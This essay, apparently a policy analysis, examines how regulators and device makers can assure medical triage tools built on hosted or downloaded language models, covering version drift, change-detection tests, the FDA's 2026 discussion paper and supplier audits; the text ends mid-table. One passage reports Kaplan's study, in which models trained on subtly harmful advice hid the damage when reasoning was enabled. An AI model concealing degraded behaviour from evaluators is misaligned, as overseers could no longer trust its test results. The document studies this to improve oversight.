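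Suppliers publish some information about their models, including model cards, which are short documents describing a model's training, intended uses and test results. St John Lynch and colleagues note that the FDA included model cards in an appendix to its guidance on AI, but that European standards do not require them. A model card gives only a general picture of a model, so it is a poor substitute for a list of known faults.

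Some suppliers also post notices when their service goes wrong. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) covers a period in which several Claude models gave worse answers than usual. The first fault began on 5 August 2025. On 12 September the company wrote that it had found the causes and deployed mitigations, and on 17 September it marked the incident as resolved and linked to a detailed technical account. Integrators therefore waited about six weeks for a full explanation, and Anthropic wrote that it does not usually share that much detail.

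Other companies disclose less. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked several companies about sudden shifts in the output of models those companies were running. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The maker of the triage tool would not learn from any of these model cards, notices or replies which emergencies a particular version tends to miss. It could satisfy the clause on published anomalies by checking its supplier's status page every morning and evaluating everything it found there, so here too the rule fails even when the maker follows it.

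### Keeping the version fixed

In February 2025, the FDA warned people with diabetes that their phones might not deliver vital alerts (FDA, 2025). Many glucose monitors and insulin pumps use a phone app to warn of dangerously high or low blood sugar. Some users had not received the alerts, or had not heard them. The FDA had received reports in which missed alerts may have contributed to serious harm, including death, according to the American Hospital Association (2025).

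The FDA gave several causes. A patient might have left the phone in "do not disturb" mode, or connected wireless earphones that changed the volume. The phone might also have put the app into "deep sleep" after a period without use, or automatically updated its operating system to a version the app did not support.

A device maker can test its app thoroughly with one version of the operating system, but it can't stop Apple or Google from releasing the next one. The FDA advised patients to do the version control themselves by turning off automatic updates, checking the device maker's website before installing a new version, and confirming at least once a month that their alerts work. This advice can delay security fixes, and it depends on patients remembering to follow it.

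The FDA did not say how many of the missed alerts followed an update, so the warning is only partly evidence about version control. A patient who missed an alert because they forgot to turn off "do not disturb" had the same software as before. But when an unsupported update silenced an alert, the device maker might have met every requirement in the SOUP clauses.

A company that uses a hosted model is in a similar position, except that it may have no way to turn off automatic updates. The best-known early evidence that hosted models change is now mainly of historical interest. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. They asked each to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

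The fall seems to reflect a change in how GPT-4 responded rather than a loss of mathematical ability. Half the numbers were prime, so a model could score 50% by giving the same answer every time. In June GPT-4 almost always answered that the number was not prime. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. Chen and colleagues concluded that the newer version was worse at following instructions. That would matter to the maker of the triage tool, whose own instructions might tell the model to consider every dangerous cause before choosing an urgency level.

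These were two separately dated versions that customers could choose between, and OpenAI had not secretly replaced one with the other. Suppliers often offer a model under a dated name, which is supposed to refer to the same version for as long as the supplier offers it. They may also offer an undated name that refers to whatever version is current. An integrator that wants to pin a version has to use the dated name.

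In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" in August 2025 and again in October. They had another model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. They then scored the replies for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests. The word "latest" indicated that the model might change, but an integrator could not have told from the name when it did.

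The available evidence suggests that pinning works better. Over more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour, an endpoint being one model as offered by one company. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included a dated version of GPT-4o that they followed from June to December. Of the 37, 34 were in models with downloadable weights that other companies were hosting. The 37 are best read as unexplained shifts in output, because the method could not distinguish a new model from new hardware and nobody confirmed most of the changes.

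Suppliers also stop offering old versions. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In that time, which is short for a small company, the maker of the triage tool would have to choose a replacement, adjust its instructions, repeat its safety tests and work out whether a regulator needed to approve the change.

Redirecting requests to another model is more dangerous than switching the old model off, which the device maker will notice. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A product built on the first model could have kept working with one its maker had never tested. Together had recorded the switch in its public changelog, so in this case an integrator that missed it would have failed to follow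 the rules.

### Testing whether the model is still the same

An integrator doesn't have to rely on the supplier's word. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two samples. The integrator collects replies to a fixed set of prompts from a reference, such as the version it originally approved, and later collects replies to the same prompts from the service. One reply can't settle the matter because sampling makes even an unchanged model vary. So the test measures whether replies from different samples resemble each other less than replies from the same sample do. In simplified notation,

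D = s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2 × s(P, Q)

where P is the reference, Q is the service being tested, and s is the average similarity of two replies, measured by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Suppose two replies from the reference match at 20 positions on average, and so do two replies from the service. If one reply from each also matches at 20, D is 0 and there is no sign of a difference. If they match at only 14, D is 12. To find out whether 12 could be luck, the integrator shuffles all the replies into two random groups many times and recalculates D. If hardly any shuffle gives a value as high as 12, the two models probably differ.

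The test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time when given ten replies to each of about 25 prompts. The alterations included compressing the weights to save money and adding a hidden statistical watermark to the text. An integrator could therefore miss a change in nearly a quarter of such checks.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, which looks for prompts where the two most probable first words are almost equally likely. It sets the sampling randomness as low as the service allows, so the model gives its most probable first word every time unless two words are tied, in which case the output switches between them. Even a tiny change to the weights is likely to break the tie, so that only one word appears. If the integrator recorded ten replies while the tie existed, there is a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance, or about 1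 in 1,000, that it saw only the word that later survived and so would miss the change.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If a model is equally likely to reply with either of two words, three replies will all be the same word one time in four, even when the model hasn't changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore combined up to five prompts and counted a change only if the shift lasted at least four days. They detected changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, including Together's redirection of the Mistral model. Checking one endpoint every hour would have cost about 52 cents a year.

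They chose inexpensive endpoints, however, and could not find a usable prompt for roughly a fifth of the 131 they examined. The method also failed on two endpoints where the host hid the model's reasoning, because this also hid the first word of output. An integrator using one of the strongest current models may well face the same problem.

No test of this kind can prove that a service is running the right model. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a sufficiently close imitation could pass. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a host that saves money by sending a small share of requests to a cheaper model, leaving most replies unaffected. An honest host's output can also differ from a reference copy's because the host runs the same model on different hardware or software. *API-TAIL* limits the chance of flagging an honest host to 10%. At that limit, an integrator running a daily test could get about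 three false alarms a month.

An alarm also shows only that the output has changed, and the change might be harmless or even an improvement. To find out, the maker of the triage tool would have to repeat its own tests for missed emergencies and compare the results with the old ones, allowing for the variation between two runs of the same model.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found a way such a comparison could go wrong. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, increasing the share of subtly harmful advice step by step, and measured behaviour such as compliance with harmful requests. One model could reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, it behaved no differently from a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three-quarters. With reasoning switched off, the same model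 got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

The damage was deliberate, the models were small, and Kaplan did not measure triage accuracy. Still, companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. An integrator that pins the model's version should also pin the reasoning setting, and would be wise to test with reasoning on and off.

### Faults that version pinning does not prevent

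Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the company's problems in August and September 2025 to three faults in the systems that run its models. No new model version was involved, so pinning the version correctly would not have protected a customer.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so a patient using the triage tool might have received degraded answers for a whole conversation. On Amazon's service, the fault affected at most 0.18% of requests.

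The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The third was more worrying for a product like the triage tool. To save time, Anthropic's software found the most probable next tokens with an approximate method, and under certain conditions a compiler fault made that method drop the most probable token. In the earlier example, where "go" was the most likely word after "You should", dropping it would change the advice to "You should rest", which still reads naturally. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two larger models. It did not report any effect on medical products.

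Anthropic wrote that its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The same prompt could also work on one request and fail on the next. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but slowed the investigation. The company has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the systems customers use.

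An integrator's identity tests might not have done better. If it had sent 15 short requests a day while the first fault was affecting 0.8% of traffic, and every request ran the same risk, the chance of at least one reaching a wrong server on any given day would have been only about 11%. One odd reply would not have triggered an alarm. The SOUP clauses on changes wouldn't have helped either, since a device maker can't assess a change that the supplier hasn't noticed.

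### Containing a fault

In February 2016, a monitoring screen went black while a patient was sedated for a heart procedure. The system, Merge Hemo, used an ordinary computer to display and record data. Healthcare Dive reported that antivirus software, which scanned the computer every hour, had interrupted the application. Staff restarted the system in about five minutes, and the doctors completed the procedure successfully.

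Investigators blamed the hospital for not installing the antivirus software properly. By that account, the hospital failed to follow the rules, because the device maker had foreseen the hazard and relied on the customer to avoid it. But the account deserves some caution because, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Antivirus scan disables medical device in middle of heart surgery*, the device's manufacturer filed the event report with the FDA.

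Two months later, the same manufacturer, Merge Healthcare, began a recall that is harder to blame on one customer. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Eye Station and Merge Eye Care PACS* (2017) concerns two systems for storing images of patients' eyes. An antivirus scan could mistake a newly captured image for an unwanted file and permanently delete it. The recall covered every version of both products, and a written instruction gives little protection when so many installations depend on it. The FDA attributed the problem to software in the customers' environment.

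The heart monitor's failure was at least easy to notice, because everyone in the room could see the black screen. The maker of the triage tool can handle comparable failures quite easily. If the model doesn't reply within ten seconds, the tool can show a fixed message telling the patient to phone for help. The tool can also reject any reply that isn't one of the four urgency levels, and a filter like that would probably have stopped the stray Thai characters.

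Suppose a patient describes a tight throat and swollen lips after eating peanuts, and the model replies "see a doctor within a day or two". The reply arrives on time, is in good English and exactly matches one of the four permitted answers, so it passes the format check and the patient sees it. To catch the mistake, the tool would need a separate way to judge how urgent the symptoms are, which is what the device maker bought the model to do.

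A few fixed rules would help with the obvious cases. For example, the tool could send anyone who mentions a swollen throat to the emergency department, whatever the model recommends. But patients also write "my neck feels thick" or "I can't swallow properly", and the device maker will not think of every phrase. The alternative is to limit how much the product depends on the model's judgement.

A device maker could therefore isolate the model, wrap it and check its results, as engineers have long advised for SOUP, and still let a fluent but wrong answer through. This could happen even if everyone followed the instructions, which was not the case in the Merge Hemo incident.

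### What downloadable weights restore

An integrator can avoid some of these problems by downloading a model and running it on its own computers.

| Assumption | Supplier's hosted model | Downloaded weights run by another company | Downloaded weights run by the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The integrator knows the component is there | It knows the name, but may not know about filters or routing | It knows the name, but may not know how the host has altered the model | It can identify the exact file and the software that runs it |
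| It can state what the component must do | Only in part | Only in part | Only in part |
| It hears about defects | It depends on the supplier | It depends on the developer and the host | It still depends on the developer for known defects, but can investigate for itself |
| The version stays fixed | For as long as the supplier offers it, apart from serving faults | Only if the host keeps it fixed | Yes, if the integrator also freezes the software and hardware |
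| It can contain faults | Crashes and malformed replies, but not fluent errors | The same | The same |

The version is the clearest gain, because nobody can retire the integrator's own copy or redirect requests to another model.

A company loses much of this benefit if it lets another company run the downloaded model. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced different output from the weights Meta had released. Some were further from the original than a different model would have been. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) followed one version of Kimi K2 at several hosts. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, was stable throughout their observations in November 2025, while the output from another host, DeepInfra, changed at nearly every check. A third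 host, Parasail, confirmed that one change the researchers had detected came from switching hardware after a machine failed.

An integrator with its own copy of the model can at least compare such a host's replies with that copy's. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one reply from the host and typically 100 from the local copy for each prompt, then ranks the host's reply among them by the probability the local copy assigns to each. If both run the same model, the host's replies should be spread evenly across the ranks.

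Running the model locally also makes the integrator responsible for the faults that a supplier would otherwise have to find. In their trials, Leshin and colleagues detected a difference when they changed only the software that ran the model, and again when they stored the same weights at lower precision. The integrator therefore has to pin the software and the precision as well as the weights. Some models are also too large for most companies to run, which is why many use a host.

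Freezing a model also preserves its faults. If the developer discovers that the model misjudges asthma attacks and releases a better version, the integrator's copy will keep making the same mistake until the integrator learns of the new version, tests it and installs it.

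## The case for judging only the finished product

An audit of the antivirus company would probably not have prevented the loss of the eye images. The scanner worked as its developers intended and became dangerous only on computers that stored new patient images. People who favour pure product assurance think most of the risk from a foundation model also comes from where and how people use it. They would require the integrator to test the finished product thoroughly, with the model inside, but not to find out how the supplier trained the model.

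Suppose two companies build triage products on the same model. One sells to a telephone helpline, where a nurse reads each recommendation before passing it on. The other sells a chat tool to patients, who may be alone when they use it. If the model mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, the nurse will often notice, but the patient may not. The model supplier's training records are identical for both products, so reviewing them would not show why one is more dangerous.

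The integrator's own work matters too. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that prompting, document retrieval, guardrails, workflow and the user interface may all affect a device's performance. It concludes that test results for a foundation model alone are unlikely to establish that a device built on it is competent. If so, the supplier's development records are presumably no better evidence of the device's competence.

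Those records are also hard to turn into a prediction. Suppose the supplier gave the maker of the triage tool everything it had, including instructions telling the people who rated the model's answers to prefer a calm tone. A calm model might reassure someone who needs an ambulance, but nobody has a formula for working out from the instructions how many emergencies the model will miss. The maker would have to send the model emergency messages and count how many it misses. Once the maker had a reliable count, it would have little further use for the instructions.

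Someone who wants process evidence might reply that the device maker might never have thought to test for false reassurance without seeing the instructions. That is a good reason to read any records a supplier offers, but a weaker reason to reject a model that comes without them.

The general-purpose model in the triage tool may also end up in a bank's loan software and a car's voice assistant. If every integrator had to audit the supplier under its own industry's rules, the supplier might forbid the uses that brought the most auditors. In April 2025 comments on draft guidance, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents several leading model developers, requested an exemption from quality system requirements. The exemption would spare suppliers the FDA's version of those rules. In the same letter, CTA (2025) added that cloud companies may not have access to a model's training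 data, so the FDA should concentrate on performance results.

In a second letter that November, CTA (2025) argued that training data often contain proprietary information and do not always guarantee that a model will work for its intended population. The argument about guarantees is weak, since tests don't guarantee this either. The point about cloud companies is fair, but it applies only to a company hosting someone else's model, because a supplier that trained its own model had the data. The association accepts some process evidence. In April it recommended an international standard for managing AI within organisations, and in November it suggested learning from the US programme for regulating clinical laboratories, which combines process controls with proficiency tests. It mainly wants to avoid giving model developers the duties of device makers.

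### The FDA's discussion paper

The fullest official account of a product-centred approach is FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026. It is a request for comment, not policy. FDA says the paper does not indicate what evidence the agency will expect in future applications, or address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

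Under this approach, the FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device" as configured for real use. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, quotes the agency as saying it would not evaluate the foundation model "standing alone" or any other isolated part.

The FDA reasons that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for traditional testing, and compares the problem with licensing doctors. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so medical authorities test a sample of the candidate's knowledge and skills, watch the candidate work, and reassess later. The FDA's equivalents are benchmarking, clinical confirmation and monitoring after release.

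The evidence a device needs would depend on how directly it acts or tells someone to act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that the agency's examples place advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain near the high-risk end. The triage tool would be there too, even if its replies included "talk to your doctor".

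Benchmarking means testing the finished device on many standard cases without involving patients. The FDA proposes ten elements, and a device maker would choose the ones that fit its product's use and risk. The table describes each element based on Innolitics and adds an invented case for the triage tool.

| Element | What the FDA wants to probe | A case for the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Speed of escalation, false reassurance, too much or too little urgency | A patient with a rash mentions in her third message that her tongue feels thick |
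| Staying within scope | Manipulation, hidden instructions, drift in long chats, needless refusals | A patient with chest pain begs the tool to say he can stay at home |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information | A patient quotes first-aid advice that doctors have since abandoned |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | A woman in late pregnancy has a severe headache and blurred vision |
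| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, jumping to conclusions | A patient types only "bad headache" |
| Handling numbers | Doses, units, implausible values | A patient reports a blood oxygen level of 9%, probably a typing error |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercion, excessive trust in the device | A weak reader explains in his own words what the tool told him to do |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of information, long chats | One heart attack described in 20 ways, with each version sent ten times |
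| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | The same symptoms in several dialects |
| Acting as an agent | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | None, unless the tool can do something such as cancel an appointment |

Device makers would set their methods and pass marks in advance. The graders, whether human experts or language models, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. A device maker that used one supplier's model for triage therefore probably could not use that supplier's models to grade the results.

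Good benchmark results might not carry over to real patients, so the FDA describes five forms of clinical confirmation, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation: the device maker runs the device on past patients' real inputs, and may add synthetic ones where data are scarce.
2. Shadow deployment: the device works on live cases, but nobody providing care sees its output.
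3. Standardised patients: trained actors play patients and use the device.
4. Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge the device's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing where it came from.
5. Prospective study: patients or clinicians use the device while researchers follow what happens, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA adds that not every device would need a prospective study.

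### Setting an exam for the triage tool

The FDA discusses what to compare a device with, but leaves the hardest part, writing the design requirements, to the device maker. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that pass marks should come from those requirements, and that the agency does not explain how to write them for a generative device. Lenz thinks this question should arguably have come before any discussion of how to assess risk. Device makers have the same difficulty specifying a model under the SOUP rules, so changing the regulatory approach does not remove it.

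The maker of the triage tool could start from its earlier requirement of no more than 1 missed emergency in 200. Before testing, it might commit to the following plan.

| Test | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 2,000 newly written emergency messages, many of them vague or untypical | No more than 4 missed |
| Needless emergency advice | 2,000 messages that doctors consider suitable for home care or a routine appointment | No more sent to hospital than experienced helpline nurses would send |
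| Late warning signs | 300 conversations in which the danger appears only after the first message | Emergency advice in the very next reply in at least 297 |
| Shadow deployment | 10,000 consecutive contacts with a nurse helpline | Doctors who don't know the source judge the tool's advice unsafe no more often than the nurses' |
| Prospective study | 3,000 volunteers, each of whom a nurse phones within the hour and again after a week | The tool and patient together miss no more emergencies than the helpline does |

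The limit is set at four misses in 2,000 messages, although a rate of 1 in 200 would allow ten, because a tool whose true miss rate was exactly 1 in 200 would miss ten or fewer more than half the time by luck. It would miss four or fewer only about 3% of the time. The second test is needed because a tool could pass the first by sending everyone to hospital, which the FDA would count as harm.

Unlike the others, the prospective study examines what patients do after receiving advice. A patient may get the right advice and ignore it, or get vague advice and go to hospital anyway. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA would sometimes evaluate the human and the AI as a team. When patients use a tool alone, the human in that team is the patient, and the supplier has no records of how patients behave.

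Whether the tool passes could depend on what it is compared with. According to Wilson Sonsini, the options include a reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians and typical clinicians in practice. The FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with the care people would get without them, which might be delayed or non-existent. Suppose the tool misses 1 emergency in 50, helpline nurses miss 1 in 100, and people deciding for themselves miss 1 in 10. The tool's maker would have a good case in a region with no helpline, but a poor one where patients might use the tool instead of phoning a nurse.

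### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitored the device more closely after release. The maker might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance.

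Innolitics argues strongly for this exchange. It says a study done months before launch covers one version of the model and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells testing and regulatory services to such companies, but its argument fits what is known about hosted models, which can change after a study ends.

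For the triage tool, though, ordinary monitoring could miss the most serious failures. If the tool tells someone having a heart attack to rest, the conversation may end normally, and the device maker may never learn that the patient died. Clinicians reviewing the transcript could catch the error only if the patient had typed enough to reveal the emergency. The official reporting system might not help much either. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the American Hospital Association's complaint that the system only has categories such as malfunction, injury or death, without details of AI-specific risks.

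A device maker could partly address this by first releasing the tool to a few thousand people and having nurses phone everyone it advised to stay at home. That would give the maker real outcomes, at a cost, and a chance to correct dangerous advice. The FDA might still refuse to accept evidence gathered after release in place of evidence gathered before it. Lenz recalls that earlier FDA guidance also allowed such evidence to fill some gaps, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept it.

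### Who should carry the duties

By the time comments closed on 19 October 2026, the debate had widened to include who should be accountable for these devices as well as how to test them. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include both device makers and model providers, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) for testing specific tasks under the intended conditions of use, and objects to broad claims of "competency". On that view, the triage tool's maker could report how often the tool recognises heart attacks in adults' messages, but should not describe it as a competent triage nurse. The Chamber also asks the FDA not to presume that a product is riskier because patients use it, arguing that the safeguards between the output and any clinical decision matter more.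 This would help a product whose advice a doctor reviews at the next visit, but would do little for the triage tool because its patients may act at once.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance. The groups argued that the companies making these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument assigns responsibility to industry rather than clinicians, but it doesn't settle how a device maker and its model supplier should divide that responsibility.

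AdvaMed, the largest US trade association for device makers, had responded a little earlier to an FDA request about monitoring AI devices in use. RAPS quotes it as opposing new frameworks "uniquely for AI" and recommending the quality management systems that device makers already have. This position only partly supports the product-only view. It asks for nothing new from model developers, but those systems include ISO 13485's requirements to evaluate and monitor suppliers in proportion to risk, so a device maker that followed AdvaMed's advice would still have to ask some questions about the company that trained its model.

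The American College of Radiology wanted more attention to the model itself and asked the FDA for draft guidance on evaluating and monitoring foundation models, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*. If thousands of devices rely on a few models, device makers would waste effort by each looking for the same fault, and some would miss it.

### Doctors also go to medical school

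The comparison with doctors is less favourable to pure product assurance than it first appears, because a medical licence depends on more than exams. Doctors also graduate from schools that accrediting bodies have inspected, and then work under supervision for years. The research that inspired the FDA's approach included training as well as exams. RAPS quotes the agency describing proposals based on "medical training, licensure examinations, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation, and public reporting". The FDA's version has clear counterparts to the exams, supervised practice and re-evaluation, but its only counterpart to the training is a voluntary, confidential file from the model's developer.

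A doctor's training makes their exam result easier to interpret. An exam covers only a few illnesses, but examiners can assume that someone with years of experience on hospital wards who recognises a heart attack on paper will also recognise one in a patient who describes it badly. A language model might pass the same exam without that wider ability. In one test, for example, ChatGPT Health missed none of the textbook emergencies but repeatedly underestimated a single asthma case.

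The best reply to the comparison with medicine is that medicine relies on accredited schools partly because examiners can't test a doctor for long enough. A candidate can answer a few hundred questions before tiring. A device maker can send a model 100,000 messages, repeat the difficult ones 50 times, and run the whole exam again after an update. With that much direct evidence, it has less need for evidence about how the model was trained. Accrediting bodies can also learn what kind of schooling works from generations of graduates, but nobody has a comparable record for ways of training a model.

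Supporters might add that a hospital hiring a doctor doesn't inspect the medical school. The hospital can skip the inspection because an accrediting body has already done it. The comparison would excuse a small integrator from auditing its supplier, but leave open whether someone else should.

The much longer exam is a better answer if the cases are new to the model. Innolitics reports that the FDA lists contamination among the problems with public benchmarks. If a model has trained on the questions, a high score may reflect memory. A device maker usually can't tell whether this has happened unless the supplier discloses what was in the training data, which is process evidence. The device maker could avoid the problem by writing its own cases and keeping them private, or by using a set that an independent body keeps secret, an arrangement the FDA has asked for comments on. But if the model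 is hosted, the device maker has to send every case to the supplier's computers to run the test. It would then need the supplier to promise not to train on the cases, or would have to write new ones for the next round.

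## The case for verifying how the supplier built the model

The maker of the triage tool could ask its supplier to promise not to train on its test cases, but it couldn't tell from outside whether the supplier had kept the promise. People who want integrators to verify the supplier's process think many other facts that bear on safety can't be checked from outside either. Only the supplier knows what was in the training data, what kinds of answer it rewarded in post-training, which public test questions the model had trained on, and which faults its staff found before release and didn't fix.

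An integrator can find some faults by testing, but it helps to know where to look. Suppose a device maker uses a model that misjudges one unusual way of describing a stroke, which appears in 1 of every 5,000 emergency messages. A random sample of 2,000 emergency messages has about a 67% chance of containing no such description. If the supplier's engineers had already noticed the problem and reported it, the device maker could write 200 versions of that description in a day and test them all. The device maker would still need tests, but it would use process evidence to decide what to test and how far to trust the results.

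### Test questions in the training data

Imagine that a supplier reports a score of 90% on a medical exam of 1,000 questions. The training data included 400 of the questions, and the model answers all 400 correctly. It therefore got 500 of the other 600 right, and its accuracy on them is

(0.90 − 0.40) / 0.60 ≈ 0.83

or about 83%. The published score implies that the model gets 1 question in 10 wrong, but on questions it hadn't trained on it gets 1 in 6 wrong. A rival model that scored 86% with no exam questions in its training data would look worse on paper and would probably be the better choice, because patients write new messages.

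In general, if A is the published score, c is the share of questions that were in the training data and m is the model's accuracy on that share, its accuracy on the rest is

(A − c × m) / (1 − c)

The device maker knows only A. If the supplier disclosed c, the device maker could work out the worst case, since m can't be more than 1. With a score of 90% and a 40% overlap, accuracy on the remaining questions can't be lower than 83%. If the supplier also identified the overlapping questions, the device maker could leave them out and calculate the accuracy exactly. Even then, 83% might understate the model's ability. If the 400 overlapping questions were easier than the others, the model might have answered most of them correctly without training on them.

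Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, describe several ways test material can end up in a model's training data. Suppliers collect text from the web, where people post public tests. Test writers may reuse text that is already public. Suppliers may also keep, and later train on, the questions that testers send to a hosted model. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who publish scores on public tests should also publish the overlap, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals. When they checked the main models of 30 developers in 2024, only 9 came with open training data or a usable account of the overlap, though disclosure may have changed since. Sainz and colleagues, cited in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026), argue that researchers must measure contamination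 for each test instead of assuming there is none, so one overall figure would not be enough.

A developer can search its training data for test questions, which an integrator without access to the data can't do. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes such a search for a medical question-answering model. Its developers looked in their fine-tuning data for runs of eight words that also appeared in the test questions, and found an overlap of 0.12% with MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. They also had doctors write 100 new questions. The model scored 73% on these, against an average of about 75% on the public tests, and the developers concluded that memorisation had not inflated its scores. This conclusion is a little too confident, because the margin of error with only 100 questions is about 9 percentage points either way, and the search didn't cover the text used in pretraining.

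The size of the correction probably varies a lot. In an informal test cited by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4, now an old model, solved all ten of the pre-2021 programming problems it was given and none of the more recent ones. Newer evidence from medicine suggests a much smaller effect. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. For three of the sets, they also showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question, which should be difficult for a model that had never trained on it. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, but their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memory seems to have contributed little to their scores. The researchers treat this as indirect evidence, because a model might guess a question from distinctive choices, or fail to reconstruct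 one it had trained on. They write that "without knowing the training data there is no direct measure".

Their study also supports the case for testing the product. When the models answered without seeing the choices, their mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Anyone can run that comparison without the supplier's help, and it probably matters more than the overlap for a tool that lets patients type whatever they like. A device maker with its own private exam mainly needs to know the overlap when it uses published scores to choose between models or as evidence for a regulator.

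### Responsibility for someone else's model

In its 1999 guidance, the FDA wrote that a device maker using off-the-shelf software "still bears the responsibility" for the device's safety and effectiveness, and it expected an audit of the developer in the riskiest cases. Being unable to know something about a model is a weak excuse for the device maker, because it chose the model and could have chosen another or written its own medical rules.

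A better argument is that regulators hold the device maker responsible so that somebody will prevent harm, and preventing harm takes information. A supplier might agree to pay the damages if its model missed a heart attack, but the payment would not help the device maker prevent another miss.

Often neither company has all the information it needs. Suppose the supplier knows that its model sometimes loses track of details from early in a long conversation, but gives the fault a low priority because most customers find it a minor nuisance. In the triage tool, a patient might mention in his first message that he takes blood thinners, and in his tenth that he has hit his head. Blood thinners make bleeding in the brain more likely after a blow to the head, so losing track of the first message could kill him. The supplier doesn't know how the device maker uses the model, and the device maker doesn't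 know about the fault, so neither will recognize the danger unless one tells the other.

Medical device regulators have begun to ask for some of this information. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of those regulators, advises makers who use a third party's general-purpose model to assess the supplier's credibility, the model's provenance and its version history, and to consider how gaps in the information might affect safety. The draft is neither regulation nor guidance, and it falls well short of requiring an audit, since it asks device makers to evaluate the available information, not to obtain more. China's standard for pre-trained models goes further. It also sets out ways to assess whether a model conforms, according to Luo, Mao and Meng's *Interpretation of the Sectoral Standard Artificial Intelligence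 Medical Device* (2025). St John Lynch and colleagues want an international equivalent.

The most ambitious proposal comes from outside medicine, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls for independent auditors to examine the companies that develop the most capable models, with access to their confidential information. It argues that an audit of a company building on such a model "would be fully credible only if" someone had audited the model or system underneath. Several of the contributors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have a professional interest in the idea. The paper calls for assessments of each high-risk use as well, so a clean audit of the supplier would not excuse the maker of the triage tool from testing its product.

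### What a process check would cover

A hazard analysis is the device maker's list of ways its product could hurt someone, with the causes of each and the safeguards against it. The table lists the subjects a process check of the triage model could cover. For each subject, it gives an invented finding and the change that finding would make to the hazard analysis.

| Subject | What the checker would examine | Possible finding | Change to the hazard analysis |
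|---|---|---|---|
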